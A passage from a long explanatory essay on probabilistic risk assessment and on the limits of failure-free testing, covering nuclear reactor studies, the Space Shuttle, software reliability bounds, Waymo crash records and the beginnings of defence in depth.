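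In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Two months later the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a routine fault, a valve stuck open and let water escape, as a small pipe break would. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The year before, the Lewis panel had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to the study's findings on disturbances in normal operation, small leaks and human error, all of which played a part in the accident.

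The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. Its analysts reported ranges as well as single figures, and tried alternative estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur. Lewis and colleagues had called the peer review of the 1975 study inadequate, and the NRC ordered a formal review of the 1989 draft of NUREG-1150 before publishing the final version in 1990. More recently, the NRC has carried out a Level 3 study of a whole site with two pressurised-water reactors. Earlier studies had largely treated one reactor at a time, but this one includes accidents that affect both reactors at once.

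### Calculated frequencies and the accident record

Siu and colleagues collected core damage frequencies that owners had calculated for 61 American reactors, mostly in 2008 or later. These frequencies include damage caused by fires, floods and earthquakes. The lowest was about 1 in 250,000 per reactor-year and the highest 1 in 10,000, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the average implies a 5% chance of a core-damage accident over ten years. Calculations from the mid-1990s implied about 10%. Some of the improvement is real, because owners fixed weaknesses that the analyses had revealed, but some comes from changes in the calculations.

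The figures for new designs are much lower, from about 1 in 500,000 down to 1 in 25 million. At the lower end, the chance that the analysts have overlooked something probably matters more than the calculated figure, as the argument of Ord and colleagues implies.

The obvious way to check a probabilistic risk assessment is to count accidents. The world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by about 2013, and the accident rate depends on what counts as an accident.

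| What the analyst counts | Accidents | Approximate rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three melted cores counted separately | 5 | 1 in 3,000 |
| The same five, plus Fermi 1 | 6 | 1 in 2,500 |

The reactors have since run for about 5,000 more reactor-years without another core melt, which lowers the first two rates to about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 4,000.

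Counting Fukushima as three accidents makes sense when estimating how many cores will melt. But the three accidents are closer to one piece of statistical evidence, because a single tsunami started them all. Treating them as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The physicist Thomas Cochran published some of the highest estimates. In 2011 he counted 11 damaged reactors, including early experimental ones, in 14,400 reactor-years, or about 1 per 1,300 reactor-years. His 2012 data give a rate of 1 in 2,500, or 4 in 10,000. Siu and colleagues calculated from those data that, even if all reactors were alike, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 7 in 10,000.

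Their main objection is that reactors are not alike. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that every plant, in every country and decade, is a draw from the same population, which statisticians call exchangeability. Even among American plants of one broad type, the calculated frequencies differ by more than a factor of ten. Plants also adopted new equipment, procedures and training after Three Mile Island and again after Fukushima. An estimate that includes Chernobyl is therefore of little use for judging the risk at a particular plant in Ohio.

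The objection is correct, but the gap between the calculated and observed accident rates is still worth examining. If every reactor in the world had always had the calculated American average risk of core damage, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%. Excluding Chernobyl, whose design had no close Western equivalent, leaves two accidents, which is much less surprising because the chance of at least two is about 17%. The American record alone, with one core-damage accident in some 3,840 reactor-years of water-cooled plants, is consistent with a risk of roughly 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, and the calculated average is well inside that range.

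Fukushima is harder to set aside, because its reactors were of an American design and similar reactors still operate in the United States. The argument that plants have improved also has to be used with care, because engineers can truthfully make it after every accident. They could have made it in 2010, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl but before Fukushima. Siu and colleagues accept that analysts should re-examine their methods when there is a large gap between the accident record and the calculations.

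*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes only one of the accidents, Fukushima, to a kind of risk that analysts already knew about. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was wrong, and the 1975 study had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl the operators took actions that no analysis of the time covered. One accident from known causes in 15,000 reactor-years is close to Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000, so his study was about right on the risks it included but left out those that caused the other accidents.

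They conclude that the total risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. I think the upper figure is too high. It comes from two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years, a period that ends with Chernobyl, and ending the count just after an accident always inflates the rate. Chernobyl was also a Soviet reactor, whereas Rasmussen's team was analysing American ones.

### The Space Shuttle

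The Space Shuttle is a better case for comparing predictions with the record, because it was a single design that flew often. NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which is about one loss in every 68 flights.

After the first Shuttle loss, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a fatal failure was. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on Challenger, says that working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million at that rate, compared with 39% at the engineers' rate.

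The managers' figure did not come from the available data. Solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, or about 1 in 24. A range safety officer thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that careful selection and inspection might achieve 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that these figures were for uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

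NASA had once taken such calculations more seriously. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that an analysis of the Apollo Moon programme gave it less than a 5% chance of success. The head of NASA feared that such numbers would do "irreparable harm", and the agency stopped producing them. Apollo then succeeded, which made the estimate seem far too pessimistic. For the Shuttle's boosters, one study found a historical failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA substituted 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, based on "engineering judgment".

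Decades later, NASA analysts used what they had learned from the flights to estimate how dangerous the early ones had been. Benjamin and colleagues put the risk of loss on the first flight at 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was the flight that destroyed Challenger. On the newspaper's figures, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights without a loss. Either NASA was very lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high. Analysts who know how two Shuttles were lost may be inclined to give those causes a large probability.

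The risk did not fall steadily with experience either. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents. The estimated risk also rose at least once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the external fuel tank and more foam broke off and hit the Shuttle. A piece of foam later fatally damaged Columbia's wing.

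Benjamin and colleagues also estimated that a careful PRA done just before Challenger's last flight, without the knowledge gained from the two accidents, would have understated the risk by a factor of about five. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the analysts would have reported about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but the managers' figure was too low by a factor of 10,000.

### Parameters, models and missing sequences

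An analyst can be wrong about the numbers in a PRA, about the way the model combines them, or about what the model should contain. Specialists call these parameter, model and completeness uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is the easiest kind to handle. If a diesel has failed twice in 100 tests, the best estimate of its failure probability is 0.02, but the true value could easily be 0.01 or 0.06. At 0.06 for each diesel, the imaginary reactor's core damage frequency would rise from 2 in a million to about 9 in a million. Computer programs draw a value for every number from its plausible range, recalculate the total, and repeat this thousands of times to produce a spread of results.

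The spread is often lopsided. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the analyst is 90% sure that the core damage frequency lies between 1 in a million and 100 in a million. If the uncertainty follows the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is 10 in a million, but a few very high values pull the mean up to 27 in a million. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines, which gives those high values some weight. Two reports on the same plant can therefore differ by nearly a factor of three just because one gives the median and the other the mean.

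Model uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the equations are right. The beta factor, for example, assumes that a shared cause disables both diesels completely, when it might only weaken one of them. Feynman found a worse case at NASA, where hot gas had been eroding the rubber O-rings that sealed the Shuttle's boosters. Engineers fitted a formula in which the erosion grew as the 0.58 power of the heat, but some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half, and nobody understood why some joints eroded and others did not. On one flight, a ring eroded a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design had already failed. In the same way, a new bridge has no safety factor left if a crack runs a third of the way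 through one of its beams.

Analysts usually test a model by varying an assumption and seeing how much the result changes. This helps if one of the alternatives they try is roughly right.

Completeness uncertainty is doubt about sequences that are not in the model. Analysts leave some out on purpose, and Siu and colleagues give sabotage and ageing as examples. Readers can at least see from the report that these are absent. Other sequences are missing because nobody thought of them or because everybody thought them unimportant. Early PRAs dealt almost entirely with reactors at full power, until a French study in 1990 showed that the core damage frequency during shutdown could, under some conditions, be about as high as at full power. Analysts began to study fires in detail only after the Browns Ferry fire.

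The imaginary reactor shows how much one omission can matter. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood cuts off the grid and disables both diesels and the backup pump, much as the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out equipment that was supposed to be redundant. The core damage frequency is then 102 in a million a year instead of 2. Testing the diesels would not have revealed this, and the range from the computer program would not have included it, because published ranges generally cover parameter uncertainty and little else. Even so, in most of the large studies of the 1980s, the top of the range was about ten times the bottom or more.

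Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible in principle to make event trees and fault trees complete. They thought the important question was whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. Thorough searches, outside reviewers and records of near misses at other plants all help.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk that calculations miss from the launch histories of rockets. For the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers, the initial risk was about ten times the risk from known causes. For the American Atlas, it was about three times. Delta showed no such gap because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches and so revealed most of its faults. The total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers corrected each unexpected fault. They suggest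 that designers of a new system leave a similar margin between the calculated risk and the limit.

This is much better than assuming that the missing part is zero, and the difference between Delta and the others is good evidence that experience with similar hardware matters. But with a multiplier, if engineers reduce the known risks of a reactor by a factor of 100, the allowance for unknown risks shrinks by the same factor, which the rocket data don't justify. Improving the diesel generators, for example, doesn't make an unforeseen flood less likely. For a very safe design, such as one with a calculated frequency of 1 in 25 million, a fixed addition would be more sensible than a multiple, although nobody has a good way of choosing its size.

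### Totals and rankings

Critics of PRA object most strongly to the total risk figure. A figure such as 1 in 5 billion looks like a measurement, and politicians and companies quote it without its error bars. Lewis and colleagues found that people had misused the 1975 study in this way to argue that reactor risks were acceptable. The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of Lewis's panel, went further and doubted that analysts could ever use PRA to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

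The usual defence is that the total is the least important result. Engineers use PRA mainly to find the weakest points of a plant and compare ways of fixing them, and for this purpose many of the errors cancel out. With the imaginary reactor, an owner might consider three improvements:

| Change to the plant | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Add a third diesel of the same type | 1.5 |
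| Replace one diesel with an equally reliable gas turbine that shares no common causes with the other | 0.6 |
| Add a second backup pump, with 5% common-cause failures | 0.2 |

If the diesels failed independently, a third one would cut the frequency fifty-fold. Because the same faults would often disable all three, it cuts the frequency by only a quarter. The second pump is the best choice, and it would still be the best if the grid failed twice as often as the analyst assumed, because every figure in the table would double. The NRC uses PRA in a similar way when an owner asks to change a plant. It compares the frequencies before and after the change, and treats an increase of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small.

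Siu and colleagues reject some engineers' claim that the numbers are meaningless and only the insights matter. Without numbers, nobody could have ranked the three changes in the table. The numbers also have to be realistic. If an analyst deliberately exaggerates the risk of fire to be on the safe side, the owner may spend money on sprinklers when a second pump would have done more good. The NRC's advisory committee therefore wants analysts to leave caution to the decision-makers.

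A ranking can still be right despite errors that affect all the options equally, but a missing accident sequence may affect some options more than others. If the imaginary reactor has an unrecognised flood risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the second pump lowers the true core damage frequency by less than 2%. The owner would have done far better to move one of the diesels and the existing pump to higher ground, but the table would not have included that option.

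## How much failure-free testing and operation can show

Diesel generators fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. But a protection system or flight computer may never have failed, and its makers offer that record as evidence of its reliability. A longer record is stronger evidence, and it would have to be extremely long to show that the system meets the limits regulators set for the worst accidents.

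### The rule of three

Suppose a manufacturer tests a relief valve 300 times and it opens every time. A valve that failed on one demand in a hundred would pass all 300 independent tests only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the valve fails no more than once in a hundred demands.

For *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability *p* is the value that satisfies

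(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a valve passes 300 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its probability of failure per use is no more than about 3/300, or one in a hundred. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 95% confidence a single failure during the tests raises it to about 4.7. The result is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the valve may be far better than one in a hundred, but 300 tests cannot show it. The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure.

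The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure condition about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. A thousand copies running side by side would take 340 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours before retiring would accumulate only a fifth of the hours needed.

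Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), and published a fuller version in 1993. They worked out how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure |
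|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli say that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

### Finding and fixing faults

Testers usually correct the faults they find and test again, and statisticians have models that predict a program's reliability from the lengthening gaps between failures. These models work well for modest reliability targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control program. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the average time to the next failure grew nearly fourfold, but the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

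Testing has diminishing returns because it reveals the most troublesome faults first. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it brings less benefit. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure-rate trend in one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours. Even if the program handled only one input a minute in service and the testers could run it a thousand times faster, the last fault alone would take 42 years to find. A correction can also introduce a new fault. To gain confidence that it hasn't, testers have to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure, so the rule of three applies again.

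### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate. An operator may prefer to know how likely the system is to keep working, and Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayes' theorem. They start with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally likely. A system with rate λ survives *t* hours with probability e^(−λ*t*), so *t*₀ hours without a failure make high rates less believable in the same proportion. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of surviving a further *t* hours is

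*P* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

| Further hours, after 1,000 without a failure | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | one in a million |

Giving equal weight to every failure rate, however high, is unrealistic because it means taking seriously the possibility that the system fails every second. Littlewood and Strigini admit this and try other starting beliefs. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million. One set of starting beliefs that leads to this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test raises the assessor's estimate only from 46%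 to 50%.

Nearly all the confidence in that example comes from the assessor's starting beliefs. This is legitimate if the assessor has good evidence for them. Engineers offer three main kinds of evidence: redundant versions, good working methods and mathematical proof.

### Redundancy, good practice and proof

If one program fails too often, a designer can commission several from separate teams and use the majority answer. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and give a wrong answer once in a million runs. Two will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but if they don't, it could happen anywhere from never to about once in 100 hours.

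Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, much as a shared cause can disable both diesel generators in a power station. This happens even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each of two programs fails on one demand in 1,000, but all the failures fall on a difficult 1% of demands, where each program fails a tenth of the time. Both programs then fail together on one in 100 of the difficult demands, or one in 10,000 of all demands. That is 100 times the one-in-a-million rate that independence would give.

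In experiments, separate versions have improved reliability, but much less than they would have if they failed independently. To show that a particular set of programs is independent enough, testers would have to measure how often two of them fail together. If the target is one in a billion, they would have to show that double failures are at least that rare, which takes as much testing as before.

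A development method's past success is also limited evidence that its next system will be excellent. If the method has produced *n* excellent systems in *n* attempts, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the chance that the next system will also be excellent is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so there is still a one in twelve chance that the next system will fall short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody has established that all ten systems were excellent.

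Aviation regulators relied on good practice for software. Their guidance set no numerical limit for software errors because they judged that no available method could support one with enough confidence. Airbus flight controls with separately developed software have since flown for a very large number of hours, apparently without a critical failure of that software. This record is strong evidence for the aircraft that produced it, but it did not exist when they were first certified.

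A proof about a program covers every input without testing, but it applies to a written description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. This problem is harder to fix than mistakes in the proof itself, which better tools reduce.

In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the aircraft used whichever one was judged healthier. That one had a fault that prevented it from sending its correct commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning system used its signal only if both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace the problem to requirements that wrongly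 defined a healthy computer, so proving that the software met those requirements would not have helped.

An assessor who combines a long test, a good development record and a partial proof should be more confident than with any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the gain is small compared with a gap of several powers of ten. They accept that extremely reliable systems exist. American telephone exchanges, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time before a large outage in 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody could have known the exchanges were so reliable until they had been in use.

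### The argument twenty years later

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the question and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the simulator was realistic and whether the oracle, the program that checks the test results, could recognise a wrong one. Requirements had also become stricter, from a probability of failure on demand of one in 10 million for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor to one in a billion for the system proposed for a British EPR.

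They also corrected the common misreading, shared by some supporters, that their 1993 paper had set a fixed limit on what anyone could claim for software, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The paper had mentioned a limit of one in 10,000 from British nuclear guidance, but Littlewood and Strigini had proposed none of their own. What an assessor can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They wrote that "claiming that the same limits apply to all systems would be absurd," since software includes both a protection system of a few lines of code and a national air traffic control network.

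Opponents of using failure probabilities for software drew two different lessons from the original paper. Some engineers wanted stricter methods and considered the probabilities a waste of effort and a temptation to self-deception. Others argued that regulators were right to certify aircraft software without trying to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a billion, since nobody could do it. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the dispute is about which methods make accidents rarer, so settling it requires probabilities. I think they are right, and that an operator can still learn something useful from a calculation that leaves an assessor with little confidence.

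### The probability of perfection

Software does not wear out, so a program with no fault that could cause a dangerous failure will never fail dangerously. Littlewood and Rushby call such a program perfect, and the probability of perfection is the probability an assessor assigns to a program being perfect. The assessor can then treat "it cannot fail" as a hypothesis that evidence can support or refute.

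We can give a probability that a program is perfect, even though it either is or is not. This probability can be interpreted as the fraction of programs that would be perfect among all those that similar teams, using the same methods, might have written for the same job. It can also be treated as a degree of belief.

The idea suits the evidence that engineers have. Reviews, simple designs and proofs are meant to remove every fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that these measures are evidence that no faults remain, but offer little reason to choose one small failure rate over another. An engineer may reasonably think that a very simple program is probably right, but would struggle to explain why a complicated one should fail once in 10 million demands rather than once in 100,000.

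Over long periods, confidence that a program is perfect can also be more useful than confidence that it rarely fails. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each demand has only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without failure, and its chance of handling 10,000 is close to zero. If an assessor is justifiably 90% sure that a program is perfect, its chance of handling any number of demands without failure is at least 90%.

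Failure-free tests can raise the probability that a program is perfect, but how much depends on how often the program would fail if it were imperfect. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail an average of once in 1,000 demands. A faulty program would pass 4,600 tests only 1% of the time, so after 4,600 passes the assessor is 99% sure that the program is perfect. If a faulty program would instead fail once in a million demands, it would almost certainly pass the same tests, so passing would barely change the odds. In either case, a single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero.

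*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) suggests no longer trying to distinguish perfect programs from nearly perfect ones. It calls a program "quasi-perfect" if its failure probability is so low that it will probably never fail in service. For a reactor protection system that has to act twice a year for 50 years, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per demand gives a 99% chance of no failures in 100 demands.

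### Two protection systems at Sizewell B

Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and the secondary one is much simpler and uses none. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues report in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the primary system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because the secondary system could be relied on more. Regulators accepted this figure, and extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported it.

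The two figures cannot simply be multiplied if both systems may contain faults. In that case the chance that both fail on a demand is

*P*(both fail) = *p*(A fails) × *p*(B fails) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two systems find the same demands difficult. Nobody has a good way to measure it for a particular pair. Littlewood and Rushby found a way around it when one system, B, is simple enough that it might be perfect. Both systems can fail together only if B is imperfect, so

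*P*(both fail) ≤ *P*(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*(A fails) × *p*(B is imperfect)

The first step is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probabilities can be multiplied because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, a difficult demand that causes A to fail does not make B more likely to contain a fault.

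Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 1,000 for the failure of A and 1 in 100 for the imperfection of B, which multiply to 1 in 100,000. They add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that could make both systems fail, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs. The total is about 1 in 50,000.

This is a respectable result from modest assumptions, though it is 200 times worse than the 1 in 10 million required for Sizewell B. Better systems would not help much. If the probabilities that A fails and that B is imperfect were each 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the allowance for shared mistakes would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000.

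The bound holds only if each system can make the reactor safe on its own and the two share almost no equipment. Perfection has to mean meeting the plant's real safety needs, since a program can correctly implement a flawed specification. If final testing reveals even one failure in B, the claim of perfection is lost and the designers must replace it. The calculation covers only failures to act, not unnecessary shutdowns, and a second system adds another source of those. The weakest number is the 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in judging such probabilities. A record of how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false would help, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody keeps one.

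Another difficulty is that assessors do not know the two probabilities, and their beliefs about them may be linked. Seeing A fail may suggest that the whole problem is harder than anyone thought, which makes a fault in B more likely as well. Suppose an assessor thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard:

| | A fails | B is imperfect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 2 in 10,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.4 in a million |
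| Hard problem | 18 in 10,000 | 18 in 1,000 | 32.4 in a million |
| Average | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 16.4 in a million |

Multiplying the averages gives 10 in a million, which is too low. Littlewood and Rushby had seen this problem. They argued that only shared mistakes should link the two beliefs, so their extra allowance would cover it. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later treated the link as a general problem that most assessors cannot quantify.

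One remedy, from Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that the probability of imperfection in B is below 1 in 10,000, can be at least 85% sure that the combined figure is below 1 in 100 million. This holds whatever the dependence between the two beliefs. But it leaves a 15% doubt and doesn't show how bad the system might be if that doubt is justified.

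### Choosing the worst reasonable starting point

Since starting beliefs matter so much, an assessor could choose convenient ones. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against this. The assessor makes only the few statements that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever starting beliefs consistent with those statements give the most pessimistic answer.

Bishop and colleagues introduced it with an expert who will say only that a system has a 99% chance of failing less than once in 2,000 demands. In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the system fails once in 2,000 demands and a 1% chance that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, almost all of it from the expert's doubt. An expert who claimed less than one failure in 10,000 demands would have to be 99.91% sure of it to get this chance down to 1 in 1,000 without any tests.

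Testing helps quickly at first because it rules out very unreliable systems. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls from about 1 in 95 to 1 in 1,750. It then slowly approaches 1 in 2,000 but never goes lower, because the expert has made no claim about anything better. If the expert also gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults, enough failure-free tests will bring the figure below any chosen level.

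In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, published in November 2025, Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for the chance that software will handle its next *m* demands. They compared it with a common starting belief, that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under that belief, software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure to support a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46. They then kept only a few facts about the same belief, such as the probability it gives to values below 1 in 10,000, and assumed the worst case for the rest. For this claim and two similar ones, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 52,000 demands.

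So roughly nine tenths of the cautious test programme is needed to replace assumptions built into the convenient starting belief. One failure raises the total for the 99% claim to about 9,200 demands under the convenient belief and to between 52,000 and 63,000 under the cautious ones. If the assessor has made too few statements at the outset, a single failure can make the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow.

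Salako and Muhammad emphasise that no assessor really holds the worst-case beliefs, so an operator who acts on those beliefs may reject a good system. For a reactor's protection system, that is usually less harmful than accepting a bad one. The method still requires the assessor to state a few prior beliefs honestly, and even with it, an ordinary test programme cannot show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

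### When a clean record becomes suspicious

All these calculations treat tests as independent, but their results can be correlated. A test program may repeatedly include easy cases, or an oracle may miss a certain kind of error every time. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result as the first, so a million passes provide no more evidence than one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allowed for dependence between tests by adding the probability that one failure follows another. They considered assessors who want to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and who see a 5% probability that test results tend to repeat. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessors' worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

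A good system that fails on average once in 100,000 demands will almost certainly fail at least once in a million. If it passes all million, a defect in the testing becomes a more likely explanation than a good system. An engineer can check for such a defect by planting known faults in a copy of the program and seeing whether the tests catch them.

The result changes if the assessor allows that the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also produce a failure-free record. Salako and Zhao's other 2022 paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, finds that confidence then keeps rising, but only to a ceiling. The ceiling is about 93% for an assessor who starts out 70% sure that the system has no faults and allows a 5% chance that test results tend to repeat. The paper also finds cases in which a few scattered failures eventually leave an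 assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests can detect a failure.

### What driverless cars have shown

By the end of June 2026, the American robotaxi operator Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Its cars do crash, so this record cannot support a claim that they never will, but it supports comparisons with human drivers very well for the more common kinds of crash.

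Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the company reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, allowing for chance alone.

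An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo vehicles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The difference varied widely by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

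Deaths are much rarer, so they require many more miles. Salako and Zhao use an American figure from 2013 of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The rule of three then gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without any fatal crash:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| No worse than the average human driver | 275 million |
| At most half the human rate | 550 million |
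| At most a tenth of the human rate | 2.75 billion |

Waymo's total is just short of the 275 million miles needed to support the weakest of these claims. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise that requirement to about 435 million. The serious-injury figures make a large reduction in deaths plausible, but only assuming the cars avoid fatal crashes about as well as serious ones.

The miles were also driven on particular kinds of road. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The national death rate includes motorways and country roads as well. Driving in central Phoenix, for any number of miles, cannot show how the same car would behave on an icy mountain pass.

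Consecutive miles are not independent tests. A sudden change in conditions can cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and cars that share software can all make the same mistake. Unlike one human driver's bad habit, a fault introduced by a software update can affect the whole fleet at once, and the miles driven before the update provide no evidence of it.

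## Defence in depth: protection against what the analysis missed

No list of accident sequences is complete, and no test programme runs long enough to prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers therefore add protection that should still work if their analysis is wrong. In nuclear plants, they arrange this protection in successive levels, each meant to work if the one before it fails, an approach called defence in depth.

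Defence in depth was originally a military term. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War, and its use in reactor safety to the 1950s. Early versions had fewer levels. According to the history in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1999), a senior regulator described three levels to Congress in 1967: sound construction and operation, systems that stop a mishap from growing, and systems that confine radioactive material.

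### The five levels

The IAEA's defence-in-depth scheme has five levels. *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2016) gives examples of the equipment and plans at each level.

| Level | Aim | One provision |
|---|---|---|
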